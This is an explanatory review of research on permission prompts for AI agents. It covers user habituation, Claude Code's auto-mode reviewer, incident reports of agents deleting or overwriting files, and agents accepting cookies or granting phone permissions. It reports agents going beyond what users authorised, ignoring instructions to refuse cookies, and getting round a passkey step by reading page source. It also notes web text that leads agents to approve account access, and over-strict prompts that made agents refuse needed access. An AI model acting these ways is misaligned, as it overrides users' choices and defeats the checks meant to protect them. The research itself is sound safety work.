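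Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a higher approval rate, 97%. It argues that a rate this high suggests many people are clicking by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If they are, a careful person would also approve most of them.

Suppose people answer 1,000 prompts and refuse 30, which gives the 97% rate. Suppose also that they never refuse a harmless request. How attentive they were then depends on how many requests deserved a refusal:

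| Requests that deserved refusal | Refused | Wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 (100%) | 0 |
| 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 (50%) |
| 300 | 30 (10%) | 270 (90%) |

The approval rate is the same in every row, so it doesn't show whether people paid perfect attention or almost none. The rise from 93% to 97% could have happened because people became less careful, the agent made fewer bad requests, or the mix of users changed.

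Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may well read plans more closely, but they can also reject a plan because they would prefer a different one. They have less reason to want an alternative to a command that lists the files in a folder.

The approval rate also leaves out people who no longer see the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Many users have also written standing permissions for programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. These choices are clearer evidence that users grant too much permission than the 93% approval rate, although someone who bypasses the checks inside a well-isolated sandbox may be acting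 sensibly.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a lasting preference, so software shouldn't treat them as permission for future actions.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Measuring attention requires some requests that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

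Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who click through prompts quickly, which would exaggerate the decline.

This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but the testers worked in a test environment where their own files weren't at risk, and they may have assumed that nobody would let them do real damage. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

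The change made automatic review the default. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, the reviewing model let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

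Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work.

### How habituation develops

The testers' decline over a session is what one would expect from habituation, the fall in attention to a prompt after repeated exposure to similar ones. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain that the brain forms a model of a warning when a person first sees it. The brain automatically compares later warnings with that model and responds less if they seem to match, so the person can miss a detail that has changed. They cite an earlier experiment in which only 14% of people immediately noticed new text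 in a dialog they had just seen many times.

To observe habituation directly, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. Each day, people saw 40 security warnings four times each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed colour, gained a symbol or moved. The researchers also showed new images of ordinary software each day to separate habituation from tiredness.

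As the warnings repeated, activity in the brain's visual areas fell and people's eyes stopped at fewer points on the screen. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week. Both measures fell more slowly for the warnings that changed appearance. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) had already found a sharp drop in visual processing after only the second exposure. Anderson, Vance and colleagues concluded from another brain-imaging study that habituation comes from how the brain works rather than from laziness or carelessness.

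Less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 102 students. Each weekday the students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them never to install an app that requested any of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card.

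Students rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% at the end. The rejection rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing. Both groups had the same chance to learn that installing a risky app had no bad consequences, so although some students may have learned this, it doesn't easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups.

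The students saw only about five warnings a day, whereas a programmer may see dozens or hundreds. Someone using an assistant to book travel would probably see fewer prompts than a programmer, but they may look much like everything else on the screen. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that habituation to ordinary notifications can carry over to security warnings, and that making the warnings look or work differently reduces the effect. If a request to approve a payment looks like a request to add a calendar entry, users may approve it just as quickly.

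A prompt that looks different every time might hold attention but be harder to tell from a fake. In Harbach and Johnson's browser survey, people were better at identifying who was showing a dialog when the dialog was familiar. A distinct, consistent design for payment prompts seems a reasonable compromise, but none of these studies tested one for agents.

### Public reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

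They found that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for instance because the user had turned on what programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. Those numbers add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both problems.

A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it displayed a dense line of shell code and offered an option never to ask again about the editing command. Reading such prompts more carefully might not have helped, so inattention shouldn't be blamed for every bad approval.

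User review was only part of the problem. Zhong and colleagues found that the model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218. The causes often overlapped. One person turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The reports don't establish how much automatic approval increases the risk, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble. The 80 reports are 28% of the total. If about a quarter of all sessions ran without permission checks, as Anthropic reports for interactive sessions in Claude Code, that share would be close to what one would expect if automatic approval made no difference. This comparison is very rough, since the reports cover 13 products and a longer period than Anthropic's figure.

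Public reports are also a biased sample. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, and they can't report a leak they never noticed. Security researchers supplied the reports of incidents that the affected users didn't notice. Yan's experiment suggests that people who approve an unrequested action by hand might also not report it, because they might not think of it as an incident.

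### Programmers and other users

Programmers aren't typical consumers. They are better at reading commands, and they often have backups and earlier versions that let them undo a bad edit, while a consumer can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. On the other hand, "Pay 268 euros for Friday's flight" is easier to judge than a line of shell code, and someone who sees one such prompt a month has less opportunity to become habituated. Consumers could therefore be more or less careful than programmers.

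Programmers may also set different limits from other users. Most of those in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they would never give an agent access to their email, yet consumer assistants commonly offer email connectors. The programmers may be more cautious about privacy, or they may see no reason for a coding agent to read their messages.

Anthropic is nevertheless moving the same design beyond programming. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week. The data it published with the decision cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how often a person organising a trip would miss a harmful request, or how well the reviewing model would recognise one.

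### What people do with prompts in Chrome

The best large record of how the general public answers permission prompts predates these agents. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) analysed 28 days of Chrome usage data, ending on 30 June 2023, from more than 100 million desktop installations. The prompts were browser dialogs that web pages triggered.

People allowed 14.6% of the prompts and denied 8.8%. They ignored 42.7% and dismissed 33.9% with the "x" button. If a prompt was ignored or dismissed, the site got no access during that visit but could ask again on the next one.

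Chrome's users may approve fewer prompts than Claude Code's users because ignoring a prompt has different consequences, rather than because they are more careful. Someone who ignores a location prompt can usually carry on reading the page, whereas a coding agent waiting for approval can't carry out the action. A person who paid no attention to either prompt and did whatever was easiest could therefore have a low approval rate in Chrome and a high one in Claude Code.

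What the site requested also made a large difference, as did whether the person had just clicked or typed on the page.

| Request | Allowed with no click or keypress in the previous five seconds | Allowed after a click or keypress |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 10.4% | 19.9% |
| Location | 9.0% | 27.4% |
| Microphone | 60.9% | 65.1% |
| Camera | 66.8% | 70.3% |

People usually know why a video-call site needs their camera, so they have an obvious reason to allow it. Only 16.1% of these four kinds of prompt followed a recent click or keypress. People who had just interacted with the page were barely surer why the site was asking, which suggests that asking straight after an action does little to help people understand a request. Those who click may mainly be people who already wanted the feature.

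Harbach also showed people short questionnaires about five seconds after a prompt had disappeared, because he couldn't tell from usage data whether someone had ignored a prompt on purpose or never seen it. He analysed 25,706 responses. Of those who had allowed a request, 73.1% chose at least one reason that he classed as rational, such as wanting a feature that needed the access or trusting the site, and only 6.2% said they had wanted the popup to go away. Of those who had ignored a prompt, 51.4% gave a rational reason and 30.4% said they hadn't noticed it.

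These answers give some support to Chromium's claim that people often decide sensibly about such requests. But fewer than 2% of the people invited answered any questions, and those most annoyed by prompts were probably less likely to respond. People also chose their reasons from a list afterwards, which made it easy to pick a respectable one. Harbach also left out of the usage data any prompts that Chrome had already made less prominent, including those it predicted people would refuse.

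People in this study handled prompts from pages in their own browsers. An agent may open a page the person has never seen, and Chrome's 2023 data can't show whether the person would understand why that site requests their location.

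## Tests of agents that answer consent dialogs themselves

When an agent opens an unfamiliar web page, it may answer the page's consent requests before the user can decide. For example, if an agent searches for fares to Lisbon, many of the sites it visits will show a banner about cookies, small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. The agent can click "Accept all" and report the fare without the user seeing the banner.

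### Which dialogs an agent can reach

A cookie banner is part of the web page, so an agent that operates the page can click it. The browser draws its permission prompts outside the page, where many agents can't reach them. An agent that controls a whole phone or desktop may be able to press the operating system's buttons too. The person normally has to answer a card in the assistant's app, because the agent is working on the website rather than in the app.

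Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, tested eight commercial agents on a shoe shop website they had built. They asked each agent for the lowest price, and some pages showed a cookie banner or triggered a browser permission prompt. Only three agents could interact with the browser's prompts. For some of the others, fixed settings determined the answer. Browser Use, an open-source agent, always allowed notifications, while another agent, Director, always denied them, so neither a person nor a model considered those requests.

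Most agents ignored, closed or rejected a cookie banner when it left the page readable. But when the price was hidden until they answered the banner, four of the eight agents accepted all cookies, although the button for refusing was just as easy to click.

### Cookie dialogs in "Invisible Consent"

Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues measured how often agents accept cookies in *Invisible Consent* (2026). They ran 24,120 trials in a real browser on mock websites, including a weather site, a shop and a social feed. Each site opened with a cookie dialog that blocked the page. The agents used Browser Use with one of six language models. Some received only their task, and others were also told, "You MUST deny all cookies for user privacy." A third condition presented the task as an emergency.

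Without the privacy instruction, agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they explicitly answered the dialog. With it, they still accepted in 14.4%. The design of the dialog made a large difference:

| Cookie dialog | Accepted, no instruction | Accepted, told to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No button for declining | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Boxes ticked in advance | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative language | 98.6% | 12.1% |
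| "Accept" highlighted | 95.1% | 13.6% |
| Plain version | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| "Consequence banner" | 24.6% | 2.8% |

Two other designs gave results close to the plain version's. A site's designer therefore has a lot of influence over an agent's answer, particularly if the user hasn't said what to choose. The dialog in the top row offered no direct way to refuse, so that result isn't simply a failure of judgement. But a user who says the agent "must" deny cookies would probably want it to leave the site or ask what to do.

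The instruction also worked much better with some models than others. Acceptance fell from 88.1% to 1.8% with Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 98.0% to 46.7% with GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted in 25.6% of trials, compared with 2.7% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current products may behave differently.

The 84.5% figure probably overstates how often agents accept cookies across the web, because every dialog in the experiment blocked the page. In a smaller test reported in *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), GPT-4o never accepted a banner it could ignore but accepted a blocking one in 8 of 10 trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted both kinds every time. None of the three accepted a deliberately sensational dialog with contradictory claims. This seems to conflict with Saito and colleagues' result for manipulative language,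 but models may recognise a dialog that looks like a scam more easily than ordinary commercial pressure.

On real sites, accepting the cookie notice leads to many more cookies. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) found an average of 12.7 cookies per site before any answer, 12.8 after a refusal and 50.6 after an acceptance. The harm on one site may be small, but an agent can visit dozens of sites for one errand. Saito and colleagues note that tracking systems often treat the agent's click as authorisation even if it isn't legally valid consent.

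### Phone pop-ups with only the task changed

Phone permissions can expose more than cookies do. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents based on four models, which it calls Doubao, Gemini, GPT (specifically GPT-5) and Qwen. The agents carried out 67 tasks in five Android apps, and the researchers inserted a permission pop-up at the third step. Some pop-ups requested access the task needed, such as the microphone for a video meeting. Others requested access for an unrelated feature, such as contacts for sharing alarms with friends. The agents received the pop-up's text as well as a screenshot, so they didn't have to read it from the image.

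In one comparison, the researchers changed only the task. In both conditions, the pop-up requested access to the user's contacts for Calendar "to let you share playlists", which is an odd request from a calendar. The agent was working on a task in PiMusic, a music player, in one condition and on a calendar task in the other. Neither task needed access to the contacts.

| Model | Allowed during a music task | Allowed during a calendar task |
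|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 0 of 10 | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Gemini | 6 of 9 (67%) | 14 of 14 (100%) |
| GPT | 0 of 12 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Qwen | 0 of 10 | 13 of 14 (93%) |

The agents may have approved because the name on the pop-up matched the app they were using. In a separate test, changing only the name on the pop-up from Calendar to PiMusic during calendar tasks reduced grants from 26 of 32 to none. During music tasks, though, the agents granted PiMusic's request only slightly more often than Calendar's (12 of 32 against 9 of 32), so a matching name can't be the whole explanation.

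The numbers are small and the pop-ups were artificial, but all four models also granted permission more often when the researchers repeated the comparison with a different pop-up and tasks involving contacts. A user who asks for a calendar entry hasn't even implicitly authorized opening their contacts, because the entry doesn't require it.

The researchers also tried adding instructions. In a short reminder, they told the agent to check whether the task required the permission. In a longer version, they gave it four steps to follow and told it to deny anything that wasn't strictly necessary.

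| Share of requests allowed | Doubao | Gemini | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed access, nothing added | 74.2% | 100.0% | 67.6% | 95.5% |
| Needed access, short reminder | 68.2% | 94.0% | 34.9% | 92.6% |
| Needed access, four steps | 27.9% | 31.8% | 16.2% | 52.9% |
| Unneeded access, nothing added | 26.8% | 69.2% | 25.6% | 56.1% |
| Unneeded access, short reminder | 15.7% | 22.7% | 2.6% | 18.2% |
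| Unneeded access, four steps | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

The four steps nearly eliminated unneeded grants, but they also made the agents refuse most of the access that tasks needed. One needed permission let the Clock app send alarm notifications. An agent that refused it could still report that it had set the alarm, and the user might not discover the problem until they overslept.

No wording worked well for every model. On a smaller set of calendar tasks, the four steps led Doubao to allow all 8 needed requests and none of the 8 unneeded ones, while GPT allowed only 1 of the 8 needed requests. A developer who changes the model would have to test the instruction again.

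These pop-ups were ordinary requests rather than attacks. Hossen (2026) found in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that text on a web page can also lead browser agents to approve account access that the user never asked for.

### Handing the dialog back to the person

The most direct remedy is for the agent to stop and let the user answer. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, OpenAI's Operator stopped to ask the user in 5 of 16 tasks with manipulative designs, Claude's computer-use agent did so in 4, and four models running on Browser Use never did.

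The researchers then had 22 people do half the tasks alone and watch recordings of Operator doing the other half. When a confusingly worded checkbox would have shared their data, 45.5% avoided it alone and 81.8% while watching the agent. With settings selected in advance, the figures were 33.3% and 80.0%. But when a site misled people into thinking they had to register, they did worse while watching (25.0%) than alone (40.0%). Each percentage comes from only about 11 people. Participants also often avoided the manipulation by ending the task, which in the Lisbon errand would leave the user without a ticket.

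People almost always examined an action when Operator explicitly asked them to confirm it, so asking a specific question seems more reliable than expecting them to watch. But it also interrupts them more often. If the assistant compares fares on 12 sites and asks about each site's cookie banner, the person gets 12 prompts before choosing a flight. They may start approving prompts without reading them, and the search has to wait whenever they leave the screen. It makes more sense to save prompts for choices that matter, such as access to a calendar.

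The agent also has to wait for a reply. Ukani and colleagues write that Google's Project Mariner asked users how to respond to cookie banners, but their results table lists it as notifying users that it would accept. If Mariner accepted without waiting for a reply, it treated silence as agreement.

### Carrying a preference the person has stated

Software can avoid most of these interruptions by applying a choice the person made earlier. Consenter, a browser extension, lets people set their cookie preferences once and sends them to each site. If a site doesn't accept the signal, the extension hides the site's banner. Its developers say Germany's data protection commissioner has officially recognized it. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) points out that Global Privacy Control, a simpler browser signal, doesn't let people share certain data with some sites but not others.

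However, an agent's browser may not carry over a person's preference. None of the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues tested sent this kind of opt-out signal. One version of Browser Use came with an extension that removed cookie banners by accepting them, which its users might not know. Perplexity's Comet blocked the banners without recording any choice, which avoids both the interruption and the unwanted acceptance.

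Sites also need a reason to obey the signal. A proposed EU rule, Article 88b, deals with choices sent by the browser. *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), says the rule's fate depends on negotiations between the EU institutions. It cites an estimate that browser-level choices would be worth $4.60 a week to each US user, partly because users would spend less time on banners.

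Hossen tested a stricter version of the same idea for account access. Before the agent starts, the service receives the exact approval that the user's task names, and it rejects any other. With this check, the service blocked the unrequested action in all 70 test runs and allowed the requested action in all 73 runs where the task named it.

The drawback is that users have to be specific. The check would reject "finish whatever setup is left", even if the remaining step were harmless, and the user would have to restate the task in more detail. The service must also be able to identify the agent as an agent and receive the user's instruction through a channel that web pages can't alter.

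### Steps only a person can complete

A service can require a step the agent can't complete, such as confirming with a passkey. A passkey is a digital key that replaces a password, and the person usually unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. If an airline required this before each purchase, an agent without access to the passkey could prepare a booking but not complete it.

Requiring a person to complete a step protects only what the service withholds until the step is done. In one of Ukani and colleagues' tests, a page had instructions for ChatGPT's agent to answer a passkey prompt before seeing the price. The agent got the price from the page's source code instead. An airline would have to enforce the requirement on its own servers, where the agent can't bypass it by reading the page.

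A passkey may not always require the person to be present, either. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that develops passkey standards, announced work on ways for people to authorise agents. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists among its aims letting agents sign in on a person's behalf without holding that person's raw credentials. Dashlane, a password-manager company on the alliance's board, says it is working on how agents can use passkeys. A service that wants proof of a person's presence will therefore need to ask for it separately from the sign-in.

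A successful face scan doesn't show what the person understood. Tsipursky argues in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* that a biometric approval should cover only the transaction the person saw, as a bank's payment approval does, and should expire, for example after five minutes.

Each such step interrupts the person more than a click does, because they have to be available and have their device. If they are in a meeting when the assistant finds the 243-euro fare, the price may rise before they can approve it. That delay seems acceptable for a payment or lasting access to an account, but not for 12 cookie banners.

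### Whether "refuse all cookies" is the person's decision

A refusal has to meet fewer conditions than consent. When a site relies on consent under the GDPR, silence doesn't count as consent, so people can refuse every request without knowing who is asking or why. "Refuse all cookies" is a clear instruction, and an agent that clicks "Decline" is carrying out the user's decision. If a developer wrote the instruction without asking the user, it may still protect the user's data, but the agent is carrying out the developer's decision.

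An instruction to "accept all cookies" is different because the person can't yet know which companies will ask or what they will do with the data. Lawyers have made a similar argument about browser settings. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) argues that leaving a browser on its default settings can't be specific or informed consent to tracking. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) cites the same objection to general settings such as "accept all cookies", even though the person has chosen them.

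Vrecar goes further in *Why AI Shouldn't Decide What We Share with AI*, arguing that AI can't give consent for anyone because the GDPR requires an indication of the person's own wishes. This is convincing when the model makes the choice, but less so when the person has read about an airline's analytics cookies and tells the agent to accept only those, because the agent's click then passes on the person's specific choice. However, few people will know that much about a site before the agent has found it.

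If an agent accepts cookies after being told to refuse them, the person hasn't consented, but the site may record an ordinary acceptance. The company has to demonstrate consent, and an agent's click is poor evidence of it. The person may never learn that the agent accepted, and Saito and colleagues note that sites typically bury the option to reverse the choice in their settings. An agent that listed the dialogs it had answered would at least show the person which sites to revisit.
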